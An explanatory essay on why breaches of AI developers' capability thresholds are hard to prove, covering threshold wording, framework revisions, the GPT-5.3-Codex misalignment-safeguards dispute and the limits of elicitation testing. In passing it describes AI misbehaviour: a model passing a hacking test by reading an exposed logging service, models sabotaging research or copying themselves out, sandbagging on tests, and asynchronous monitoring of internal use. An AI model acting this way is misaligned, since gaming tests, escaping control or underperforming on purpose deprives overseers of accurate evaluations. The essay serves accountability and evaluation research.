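# Why substantive breaches of self-assessed AI capability thresholds are hard to prove

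## What a capability threshold is and what proving a breach requires

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer names abilities that would make its models dangerous and promises stronger safeguards once a model has them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. Most of these frameworks are built around capability thresholds, which are described levels of dangerous ability, such as being able to help a novice make a known biological weapon. The developer attaches required safeguards to each threshold, which may include security against theft of the model, filters against misuse, or a halt to release or training. The developer also runs the tests and decides whether a model has reached a threshold, so an outsider who disagrees has a hard time proving the developer wrong.

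Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December with one it labelled a beta. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea, reported in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve had done so by December 2025 and that nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) covers every public version that could be found and still counts twelve developers as of September 2026. Laws in California and the European Union now attach duties to these frameworks.

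### From a threat to a safeguard

Setting a capability threshold begins with a threat model, an account of who might use a model to do what harm, and by which steps. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry body to which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google belong, gives the example of people with little skill who want to make a known chemical weapon. Analysts ask what the model would have to contribute for such a plan to work, and the answer becomes the threshold. Only very large harms qualify. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company tracks three areas where it thinks AI could cause such harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research.

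Before a release, OpenAI's staff run automated tests that measure a proxy for the dangerous ability and compare the model's scores with marks set in advance. They report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The committee can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for slower and more expensive evidence such as laboratory studies. Its formal decision is called the threshold determination. If it finds that the model has crossed the threshold, it reviews a further report on safeguards and assesses whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

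Under OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds, a model's level determines which safeguards the company promises and when they must be in place. A model counts as High if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It counts as Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a one-line goal. At High, OpenAI promises safeguards against misuse before it releases the model to outsiders, and it must already protect the model against theft during development. At Critical, the promise of safeguards also covers development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model, and the company promises to stop further development until it has worked out which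 safeguards would be good enough. Keeping an unreleased model on OpenAI's own servers without misuse filters may therefore be allowed if the model is High but a breach if it is Critical.

The Frontier Model Forum calls this an "if-then" structure. Reaching the capability threshold obliges the developer to ask whether the model is safe enough with its safeguards on, but does not in itself make the model unfit for release. An accuser therefore has to prove their case on both what the model can do and how well its safeguards work.

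### Procedural and substantive breach

A developer can breach its framework in two ways. It commits a procedural breach when it skips, delays or only partly completes a promised step, such as a test, report or notice. It commits a substantive breach when a model reaches a threshold and the required safeguards are not in place.

Procedural breaches often leave a visible hole. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of published frameworks, listed six companies in December 2025 that had signed the Seoul commitments and had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Nobody needed access to a model to draw up that list. The same goes for reports on individual models. OpenAI promises, for major deployments, to publish the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations in each tracked area and its reasons for going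 ahead. If the model comes out and the report does not, anyone with a web browser can note the date. (Some procedural lapses do stay hidden. An outsider cannot tell whether the internal report on a model's capabilities ever reached the Safety Advisory Group.)

A model can cross a capability threshold without leaving visible evidence. It can break into a hardened system if a competent person with good tools and enough attempts can get it to do so. If nobody outside the company has tried, or if they tried only with a version that refuses, outsiders have no evidence that the model crossed the threshold.

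A missing report is weak evidence that a model has crossed a capability threshold. A company that withholds a report may sometimes have something to hide, but it may also have failed to publish one for a model that could not hurt anyone. Even a developer that publishes every required report on time can misjudge what its model can do. Withholding a report also deprives outsiders of test results that might have settled the question.

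### The four things an accuser must show

Proving a substantive breach requires showing that the model had the capability at the relevant time, that the framework in force then required a particular safeguard, and that this safeguard was absent or inadequate.

The proof required depends on the threshold. For cybersecurity, it might be a set of working attacks on well-defended systems, with a record showing that no human steered them. For biology, OpenAI's High threshold depends on whether the model gives novices "meaningful" help compared with the tools of 2021. The natural proof would be a controlled trial in which one group uses the model and another uses only the older tools, though people could still dispute what counts as "meaningful". The developer is by far the best placed to produce either kind of proof. OpenAI says it tests a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety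 grounds, at its highest settings and with the best available supporting software. Outsiders have only the public version, which does refuse. If they get it to do something dangerous, that is real evidence of the capability, but failing to do so is only weak evidence that the model lacks it, since OpenAI itself treats any single round of elicitation (the work of getting a model to show its full ability) as a lower bound.

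A case can fail on timing alone. Suppose a researcher shows in December that a model released in June can do what the framework describes. The developer may have updated the model in between, or the researcher may have used software that nobody had in June. Ruling out these explanations requires dated test results on dated checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, and those stay inside the company. Critical thresholds make this harder because the duty starts during development, when outsiders may not know that the model exists. Astra, a model OpenAI had in development in 2026, is an example. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed on 7 August that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that Astra met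 the threshold. Astra may have had the capability for some time before OpenAI reached either conclusion, and only OpenAI has the checkpoints needed to find out.

The third part is mostly easier, since developers publish their frameworks. But the accuser needs the text that was in force at the time of the alleged breach, and the texts change often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since 2023, five of them from 2026. Developers also do not reliably explain what they changed. Zhu traced commitments from version to version and found 392 material changes in revisions that came with some account from the developer. Developers left 30% of these changes out of their accounts, and for another 34% they indicated only the general kind of commitment affected. Zhu coded the changes with the help of language models, and no second human checked the coding. Rechecking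 changed the split between those two groups a good deal but hardly changed the total, so the combined figure of roughly two-thirds is more reliable than either percentage.

An accuser who keeps copies can compare versions and get around most of this, though not all. By late March 2025 Meta had replaced its framework file with a different text under the same version number, 1.1, so two people citing that version could be quoting different promises. Among other edits, the new text changed the trigger for withholding a model from "a catastrophic outcome" to "a threat scenario". Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance document, and its change log records revisions to the risk thresholds in March, June and July 2026. When Zhu looked for the three earlier texts, the site that hosts the document no longer offered them. Someone arguing that a model crossed one of that document's thresholds in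 April 2026 could see from the log that the wording had since changed, but could not read the wording that applied in April.

A breach is also hard to prove because OpenAI may well reply that it never promised the particular safeguard an accuser says is missing. OpenAI gives examples of safeguards in an appendix but says they are not a definitive checklist. For Critical models, the 2025 text lists no safeguards, and OpenAI promises only to halt until it has specified them. The company may also lower its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker protection, provided that it says so publicly and stays more protective than the rival.

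Outsiders can partly test the safeguards by attacking a released model to see whether its refusals hold. Researchers do this regularly and often succeed. But a developer may also use automated monitors to catch what the model fails to refuse, and restrict who gets access. Breaking one of these layers does not show that the safeguards as a whole leave too much risk, which is the test under OpenAI's standard. The evidence on the overall risk would be internal stress tests, monitoring logs and the safeguards report sent to the Safety Advisory Group.

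Safeguards during development are even harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring did not cover all of its training runs with tools before the summer of 2026. Without that disclosure, it is hard to see how an outsider could have established this without inside help. Independent auditors could in principle fill the gap, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades the leading companies, found that their frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes numerical minimum thresholds, each with a list of the evidence an auditor would need. An accuser would then at least know what evidence to ask for, though enforcement would not be possible until there was an oversight body with the power to demand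 it.

### Why four likely claims can make an unlikely case

The accuser needs all four parts, and the developer needs only one of them to fail. Suppose a careful outsider looks at the evidence and thinks that each part is 80% likely to be true, and suppose for the moment that the four are independent, so that learning about one tells you nothing about the others. The probability that all four hold is

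0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41.

Even if every step in a case looks good, the case as a whole can be more likely wrong than right. Each step would have to be about 84% likely for the whole case to reach even odds, and nearly 99% likely for it to reach 95%.

The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured such probabilities for a real model. The parts are also certainly not independent, so the proper calculation multiplies the chance of the first part by the chance of the second given the first, then by the chance of the third given both, and so on. If each part alone is 80% likely, the chance that all four hold can be anywhere from 20% to 80%. It is 80% if the parts are always true or false together, and 20% if no two parts can be false at once, because the four separate 20% chances of failure then add up to 80%.

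A leaked test log with a date on it would give an accuser strong evidence of both capability and timing. If it also recorded which protections were switched on, it might prove nearly everything the accuser needs to show. One such log would be more useful than many documents that only suggest a breach.

Other links make the accuser's case harder to prove, and one seems especially important. The more obvious a model's dangerous ability is, the more likely it is that the developer has noticed and done something about it. The last part of the case may therefore be hardest to prove when the first is easiest. Astra fits this pattern. When OpenAI declared in September 2026 that the model had reached Critical, it conceded a point that outsiders could hardly have proved themselves. The same post said that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm for release, but put off the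 fuller account of its safety testing until launch.

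## How threshold wording leaves room for rival readings

An accuser who has found the right version of a framework still has to show what its words mean. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for roughly the same danger, a model that helps people with little training make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI's High threshold requires the help to novices to be "meaningful" compared with the tools of 2021. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has used the phrase "significantly help" since October 2024, and applies it to people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers a model that gives "uplift" to actors with low to medium resources, if the result is "additional expected harm at severe scale".

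Suppose that researchers run a trial and find that 1% of novices get through the hard steps of making a known pathogen without the model, and 3% with it. (These figures are invented.) The model has tripled the success rate, and 97 out of 100 novices still fail. One reader can call that meaningful and another can call it trivial, and both have read the trial correctly. Google DeepMind's wording needs more than the trial, because expected harm also depends on how many people try and how much damage a success does:

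added expected harm = attempts × rise in the chance of success × harm per success.

If the model raises each attempt's chance of success by 0.02 and each success kills 10,000 people, it adds 10 × 0.02 × 10,000 = 2,000 expected deaths over ten attempts but only 200 over one, and no laboratory can measure how many people will try.

Stein-Perlman's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), a critical review of the current text, makes the same complaint about OpenAI's biology threshold, which could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. OpenAI puts exact numbers in its tests instead. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a coding model, gives a mark of 36.4% on a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, which was the 80th-percentile score among twelve experts with doctorates. A model that beats this mark can troubleshoot protocols about as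 well as a strong biologist, but the test doesn't show what a novice could do with the model's help. OpenAI can also change the test or the mark without revising the framework.

### What would settle each word

The cybersecurity thresholds have the same problem with different words. The table lists five terms of degree, an observation that could settle each one, and how much of that observation the developer has specified.

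| Term | Where it appears | What could settle it | What the developer specifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| "meaningful" | OpenAI, High, biology and chemistry | A trial of novices with and without the model, and a minimum effect fixed in advance | The 2021 baseline and the type of novice, but no minimum effect |
| "significantly" | Anthropic, biological and chemical weapons | The same kind of trial, again with a minimum effect | The type of person helped, but no minimum effect |
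| "many" | OpenAI, Critical, cybersecurity | A count of working attacks across an agreed list of systems | Neither a count nor a list |
| "hardened" | OpenAI, High and Critical, cybersecurity | Attacks on targets whose defences meet a written specification | No specification; the High text only adds "reasonably" |
| "novel" | OpenAI, Critical, cybersecurity and biology | A search by specialists that finds no earlier use of the method | Examples, such as new ways of controlling hacked machines, but no test of newness |

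The word "hardened" has already been difficult to apply. OpenAI's most realistic hacking test, Cyber Range, puts a model in a simulated network and gives it an attacker's goal. OpenAI concedes that these networks are not yet hardened targets because they lack the defences and monitoring that might interrupt an attack. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of the 15 scenarios but solved none of the challenges in a separate set of multi-stage attacks run by Irregular, an outside security company. People could therefore cite the Cyber Range result to argue that the model can attack "reasonably hardened targets", and the Irregular result to argue that it cannot.

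The word "including" leaves OpenAI's High threshold open to two readings. The threshold covers a model that removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, "including by" automating certain operations. Stein-Perlman reads this as requiring automation, and worries that models will make human hackers far more effective before the models automate anything. But "including" usually introduces examples, so an accuser could argue that a model also meets the threshold if it gives human hackers a huge boost.

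### Duties that depend on the model and duties that depend on a finding

Safety frameworks contain two kinds of duty. A capability-triggered duty begins when the model has the dangerous ability, whatever the developer believes, just as a speed limit applies to a driver whose speedometer is broken. A finding-triggered duty begins only when the developer concludes that the model has the ability. A developer that sincerely but wrongly concludes that the model lacks the ability therefore breaches a capability-triggered duty without knowing it, but does not breach a finding-triggered one.

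If a model's capability triggers a duty, evidence about the model is enough to show that the duty arose. But if the trigger is the developer's finding about that capability, an accuser needs evidence that the developer never made the finding it promised to make, or made one it did not believe. Such evidence would mostly be in internal messages and meeting notes.

OpenAI's framework contains both kinds of language. The company promises that systems which "reach High capability must have safeguards" before release, which depends on what the model can do. But in practice the Safety Advisory Group decides by "holistic judgment" whether a model has crossed the threshold and "therefore" recommends safeguards. The group also has the final word on whether the framework covers a model at all. The framework is probably best classified as a capability-triggered promise carried out through a finding-triggered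 process. If the group sincerely made a mistake, an accuser would cite the promise to claim a breach, and OpenAI would cite the process to deny it.

Anthropic's October 2024 policy required the company to show that a model was far enough below a threshold, or else to act as though the model had crossed it. Although this put the burden of proof on Anthropic, the duty was still finding-triggered. Version 3, from February 2026, relies more on periodic risk reports in which Anthropic sets out its own assessment, so it is also mainly finding-triggered. Google DeepMind begins its response when a model reaches an "alert threshold" in the company's early-warning tests. This is finding-triggered too, although an outsider with the test logs could at least check the score.

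OpenAI has taken a middle course in one place. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document written to meet legal requirements, requires the company to update reports on models covered by the European Union's AI Act when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its case for accepting a model's risks no longer holds. A sincere belief that the case still held would not be a complete defence, because an accuser could show that the evidence in front of the company made that belief unreasonable. The accuser would still need to see the evidence, but would not have to prove what the model can do.

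### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the marks on all three of OpenAI's hacking benchmarks. This was a precautionary classification, meaning that a developer treats a model as if it had reached a threshold without finding that it has.

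OpenAI responded with safeguards against misuse. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, acted against suspicious accounts and asked heavy users of risky functions to verify their identity. But the framework also lists safeguards against misalignment for models at this level. These address the danger that the model itself acts against its operators, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's systems.

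The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said these misalignment safeguards were missing. It argued that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the safeguards apply only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability.

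OpenAI had given that interpretation in a note in the system card, where it wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could give the impression that safeguards were necessary regardless of autonomy. It promised to make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote in a post quoted by Nolan that OpenAI seemed to be calling the criteria ambiguous "rather than admit they didn't follow their plan", and that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

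The clause is in a public table with columns for the ability, its risk of severe harm, and the safeguards. The words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" are in the risk column, where they introduce a warning that models able to get past OpenAI's technical controls could undermine its ability to manage every other risk. In the safeguards column, OpenAI wrote that it would require safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", without mentioning autonomy.

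The layout favours the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI wrote conditions into the safeguards column in that entry and in the one above it, where misuse safeguards are required "for external deployment". If OpenAI had meant autonomy to be a condition, that column would have been the natural place for it. OpenAI's reading also makes the entry largely redundant, because the framework already lists a misalignment safeguards report, under long-range autonomy, as a potential response if a model is High or Critical in any tracked area. The cybersecurity entry makes more sense if it adds something to that.

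OpenAI's reading still has some basis in the text. Safeguards address risks, and the only risk in that row that involves a misbehaving model begins with the words about autonomy. Under its procedure for choosing safeguards, OpenAI also first considers how the associated harm could plausibly occur in a particular deployment. If the harm could not occur without autonomy, a model without autonomy may not need safeguards against it. The word "guidelines" in the heading of the safeguards column gives OpenAI a little more latitude.

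Stein-Perlman publicly noted the ambiguity ten months before OpenAI cited it in February 2026. He wrote that High cyber capability "probably" triggered misalignment safeguards, but added in a footnote that they might apply only if the model also had long-range autonomy. He was not trying to excuse OpenAI, which he calls "very untrustworthy on AI safety" in the same review. His reading counts against Calvin's view that the text is clear. It also makes OpenAI look careless, since the problem had been public long before the company "recently realized" it.

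An appendix suggests another reading, which fits the text better than either side's. It lists several claims that can satisfy the misalignment standard, including that the model cannot act autonomously. On this reading, the duty applies to every model at High that OpenAI uses internally on a large scale, and the company can meet it by establishing that the model is not autonomous. The burden of proof is then on OpenAI, whereas under the company's own interpretation it has nothing to prove until somebody shows that the model is autonomous.

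That difference matters because OpenAI could not measure autonomy well. The appendix's example of suitable evidence is evaluations of long-range autonomy which show that the model "cannot act autonomously as described in the threat model". OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust evaluations or thresholds for this ability and relied on proxy evaluations, which test something measurable in its place. It named TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model carries out through a command line. An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy on these proxies and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. But failing to demonstrate an ability on a proxy test is weaker evidence than the appendix describes.

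OpenAI also assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule it out, but made the opposite assumption about long-range autonomy despite a similar uncertainty, as it could not measure that properly. Some results in the system card point towards autonomy. OpenAI wrote that the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and a US government testing centre saw the model continue to make progress on hard hacking tasks after tens of hours of analysis. The Midas Project also said that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks of autonomous work. This does not prove that the model met OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy, which requires it to carry out something like a whole cyberattack without direction, and its failure on Irregular's multi-stage challenges is evidence that it could not. But the evidence was mixed, and under OpenAI's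 interpretation mixed evidence did not create a duty.

The accuser would also have to show that the internal deployment was "large-scale", a term in the duty that OpenAI has not defined. The company monitored all internal use of its Codex coding tool through standard software, which suggests wide use, but it has not published how widely its staff used this particular model. OpenAI also classified the model as High as a precaution, so if the duty begins when a model reaches High, the company can answer that it never found that this one did. That answer would be awkward, because OpenAI said that treating the model as High activated "the associated safeguards", and it is hard to see why that phrase would cover only the safeguards against misuse.

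OpenAI came close to conceding that its safeguards were inadequate, which is usually the hardest part of the case for outsiders to prove. It stated that its monitoring of internal use was asynchronous, meaning that it reviewed the model's actions afterwards and could not stop harm as it happened, and that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment. It did believe that the monitoring gave some sign that the model was unlikely to misbehave. The argument was therefore mainly over whether OpenAI had a duty to meet that standard.

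On the text alone, the Midas Project probably had the better case that some duty applied. Whether OpenAI broke it depends on how much proof of non-autonomy the appendix requires, which the framework doesn't specify. California's attorney general would not tell Nolan whether the office was investigating, and no public ruling on the claim had appeared by early December 2026. The state sued OpenAI in November, but the introduction to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is about an intrusion in July by experimental models. The complaint's caption cites laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

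In September, the Midas Project made a different kind of claim, one of procedural breach. It alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This claim depends much less on how people interpret a table.

### How revisions move the standard

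OpenAI's note about autonomy appeared in a system card rather than in the framework it interpreted. OpenAI took the view that the note explained what the framework had always meant, which would make it apply to everything the company had done since April 2025. If the note instead changed the framework, it came too late to excuse any large-scale internal use that had already begun. Outsiders have no drafting notes with which to check OpenAI's view.

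Ordinary revisions at least leave two texts to compare. The table gives some changes that would affect an accusation.

| Subject | Earlier standard | Later standard |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, release | December 2023: no release above "medium" risk | April 2025: release at High allowed if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| OpenAI, outside review | December 2023: test results "will be audited" by independent third parties | April 2025: outside evaluation "if we deem that a deployment warrants" deeper testing, and where feasible |
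| OpenAI, autonomy | December 2023: part of the tracked category "Model Autonomy" | April 2025: long-range autonomy is a research category without High or Critical levels |
| OpenAI, large-scale hacking | April 2025: the model "removes existing bottlenecks" | May 2026, in the legal document: it also gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" |
| Google DeepMind, help with cyberattacks | February 2025: cuts costs by "an order of magnitude or more" | September 2025: "sufficient uplift" to add expected harm at severe scale |
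| Anthropic, going ahead | October 2024: no training or deployment of models capable of catastrophe without adequate safeguards | February 2026: a promise to hold back only under certain conditions, such as a significant lead over rivals |

In 2025 OpenAI changed both its release rule and the meaning of its risk labels. Fortune (2025) reported the new rule as a move from refusing to release anything above medium risk to considering models at high risk, which looks like a loosening. However, the labels in the December 2023 beta framework measured the risk left after safeguards (OpenAI, 2023), while the 2025 labels measure what a model can do with its refusals almost entirely removed, and OpenAI now assesses safeguards separately. A model rated High on the new scale could therefore have been medium on the old one, so releasing it would not necessarily have broken the old promise. Stein-Perlman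 thought the new method was better, because a safeguarded model can pass a test made up of plainly worded dangerous questions and still answer a user who knows how to get round its refusals. The revision corrected a bad measurement, but it also made it very hard to tell whether the company still meets its original standard.

The autonomy revision contributed directly to the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI moved long-range autonomy from its tracked categories to its research categories because it considered the threat models too immature. It promises to publish capability evaluations for each tracked category, but for research categories it promises only to share summaries of its findings "where feasible". Stein-Perlman noted at the time that autonomy might turn out to be the ability that triggers misalignment safeguards. Ten months later OpenAI said that it was, although the company had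 set no threshold for autonomy.

Since May 2026, OpenAI has also had a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designates as its official framework under Californian law. The Preparedness Framework remains in use alongside it. The newer document repeats the Critical cybersecurity threshold almost word for word as "Tier 3", but omits the disputed entry on misalignment safeguards and the promise to halt development at that level. Instead, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. The newer document is stricter in some respects, because it covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far below the Preparedness Framework's bar for severe harm, and requires OpenAI to publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. But anyone who repeated the February accusation about a new model would now have to explain which document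 contains the duty, since the one with legal force omits the disputed entry.

OpenAI has been slow to deliver the clarification it promised. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said it needed an approach that went beyond the existing text. In 2025 it had written that it expected to update the framework before it had a model that reached Critical, but by August 2026 it had concluded that a later model might have done so.

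Anthropic's version 3 is a larger change, because it alters what the company commits to do about danger as well as how it describes danger. The October 2024 policy committed Anthropic to its required safeguards, although a footnote said the company might lower them if another leading developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection. The February 2026 version separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moves some of the strictest measures into the second group. If an outsider shows that Anthropic has not taken one of those measures, this may prove only that the company has not followed its own advice to the industry.

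### The case for flexible wording

Developers have good reasons for not writing exact tests into their frameworks. When Anthropic introduced version 3 of its framework, it said that its models had approached some thresholds, that it was unclear whether they had crossed them, and that the science of evaluation was not yet good enough to tell. An exact threshold does not help much if nobody knows which measurement corresponds to the danger. It could even do harm, because a developer held to a badly chosen number could truthfully report that a dangerous model scored below it.

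Tests also go out of date quickly. OpenAI introduced Cyber Range with a model released in April 2025, rebuilt its set of hacking puzzles in July because some were trivial or tested nothing useful, and had added Cyber Range scenarios in three more reports by February 2026. A framework that named the April 2025 tests would have needed several revisions in less than a year, and each would have raised suspicions that the company was changing the threshold to suit its next model.

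A model can also pass a test in a way its designers didn't intend. In one Cyber Range scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex was supposed to break a faulty encryption system to obtain a password. Instead it intercepted messages to a logging service that OpenAI had accidentally left exposed, and found the password there. After OpenAI fixed the mistake, the model found the intended weakness. But if the framework had defined a threshold as solving that scenario, the first run would have crossed it without the model breaking the encryption. Developers could also exploit an exact test, for instance by training a model to do badly on the tasks it includes.

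These arguments are strongest for words such as "hardened" and "meaningful", which describe abilities that nobody yet knows how to measure well. They are a weak defence of the clause behind the February dispute. OpenAI could have written that misalignment safeguards apply only to autonomous models by adding one phrase in the right column, without a better science of autonomy. The arguments also don't explain why Google DeepMind dropped "an order of magnitude or more". The cost of an attack with and without a model is hard to measure, but both sides would at least know what they were trying to measure.

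One of OpenAI's thresholds includes numbers. A model reaches Critical in AI self-improvement if it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and can sustain that pace for several months. An accuser with the company's records could check this. But OpenAI calls it a "lagging indicator", and by the time anyone could confirm it, the model would have been speeding up research for months. OpenAI's alternative, meant to give earlier warning, is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", and people could disagree indefinitely about whether a model qualifies. Developers could reduce the problem by keeping the broad description and attaching a dated list of tests that they update publicly, which is close to what proposals for measurable thresholds recommend. The broad description would still cover dangers that the tests missed, and an accuser would at least know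 which results the developer had agreed to count when it released the model.

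## Why a low test score does not show that a model lacks a capability

Even if a threshold is clearly worded and the developer has named its tests, a model that fails them may still have the capability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol and Terra, two models in the GPT-5.6 family, "were unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets" in OpenAI's tests, and the company concluded that they had not reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. But a model's score depends heavily on how people use it, so a failure may reflect what the testers tried as much as what the model can do.

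### Capability as a best score

Elicitation includes everything a tester chooses: the prompts, the tools, any extra training, the number of attempts and the amount of computing. Write S(M, e) for the score that model M gets with elicitation method e. The model's capability is the best score that any method can produce:

C(M) = max over e of S(M, e).

A tester tries only some of the possible methods, and an untried one might produce a higher score, so the best result is a lower bound on the model's capability. Finding one method for which S(M, e) ≥ T is enough to show that a model has crossed a threshold T, but proving that it has not would require showing that every method falls short, including methods nobody has thought of yet.

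Measurement error can make a test score overstate a model's capability, so the score is no longer a lower bound. Suppose a tester tries 20 methods on 100 tasks each, and the model's true success rate is 50% with every method. The highest of the 20 scores will typically be about 59% by chance alone. Testers can correct for this by rerunning the highest-scoring method on new tasks. A score can also overstate capability if the model cheats by finding the answers without solving the tasks.

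The definition must also limit which methods count. With enough data and computing, engineers could train almost any model to do almost anything, and the result would tell us little about the original model. In the OpenAI study *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) limited the methods to those available to an attacker who can spend millions of dollars on further training but cannot build a comparable model from scratch.

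A failed test is still evidence. How much it tells us depends on how likely the testers were to find the capability if it existed. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a model can do something dangerous, and that the testers would uncover the ability 60% of the time if the model had it. If they find nothing, the probability falls to

(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7) ≈ 15%.

If the testers would uncover the capability 95% of the time when it is present, the probability that a low-scoring model has it falls to about 2%. A reader who sees only the low score, and doesn't know how hard the testers tried, cannot tell whether that figure applies.

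### How many failures are enough

Suppose a model solves a particular hacking task on 2% of attempts. The probability that it solves the task at least once in 100 independent attempts is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

For an attacker who can keep trying and can tell when an attempt has worked, the 87% is the relevant figure. A tester who stops after 30 attempts has about a 55% chance of seeing no successes (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55).

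If a tester sees no successes in 30 attempts, the 95% upper bound on the model's success rate per attempt is the value of p that solves (1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, which is about 0.095, or roughly 10%. A model that succeeded this often would almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 attempts. The tester would need 149 failures in a row to push the bound below 2%, and nearly 3,000 to push it below 0.1%.

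These calculations assume independent attempts at a single task. A 2% average over 50 tasks could instead mean that the model always solves one task and never solves the other 49, in which case further attempts would not help. Real models are usually somewhere in between. Wallace and colleagues measured how a model's success on professional-level hacking puzzles grew with more attempts, fitted a curve, and estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of them. They thought this many attempts might be feasible for a well-resourced attacker who searches open-source code for flaws in private, but would probably deter one who has to stay hidden on a live system.

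### How far scores move

The same OpenAI study shows how much a score can depend on the method. The researchers took gpt-oss, which OpenAI was about to release for anyone to download and modify, and trained it further to be as dangerous as possible. The safety-trained version scored zero on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. The researchers rewarded the model for complying, trained it to browse the web, and gave it practice on biology problems. The new version beat the approximate expert score of 20%, although it still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

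On the hacking tests, by contrast, the original model never refused, so the researchers had no refusals to remove. Further training improved its score on professional puzzles by less than the margin of error. They also trained it on another model's successful runs and had it choose among several possible next steps, but neither added more than four percentage points. In simulated networks, every version scored zero without hints. Because the researchers tried several different methods, these failures are better evidence of a real limit than one low score would be. But the researchers also saw the model give up too soon on promising approaches, and thought better supporting software might help.

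Models often score below their ability because they give up. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) found that AI agents working on software vulnerabilities often judged a task impossible and stopped, but could keep making progress when their earlier work was condensed differently.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has studied how the amount of computing a model uses affects its test results. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) covers six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. The researchers gave the models far more tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, than most testers allow. Each model attempted every task five times with feedback on whether its answers were right and five times without, and could submit up to 999 answers in a run. The table shows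 the average gain over the largest budget that testers typically use.

| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
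| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied a lot between models, and the mathematics figure is based on only 12 problems. The typical budgets for the two software tests were already large. On HealthBench, giving a model about 600 times as many tokens in a single run added almost nothing. But when the researchers split the same total budget across ten runs and counted a success if any run succeeded, the success rate rose from 50% to 78%. A tester who had tried only longer runs would have concluded that the models had reached their limit.

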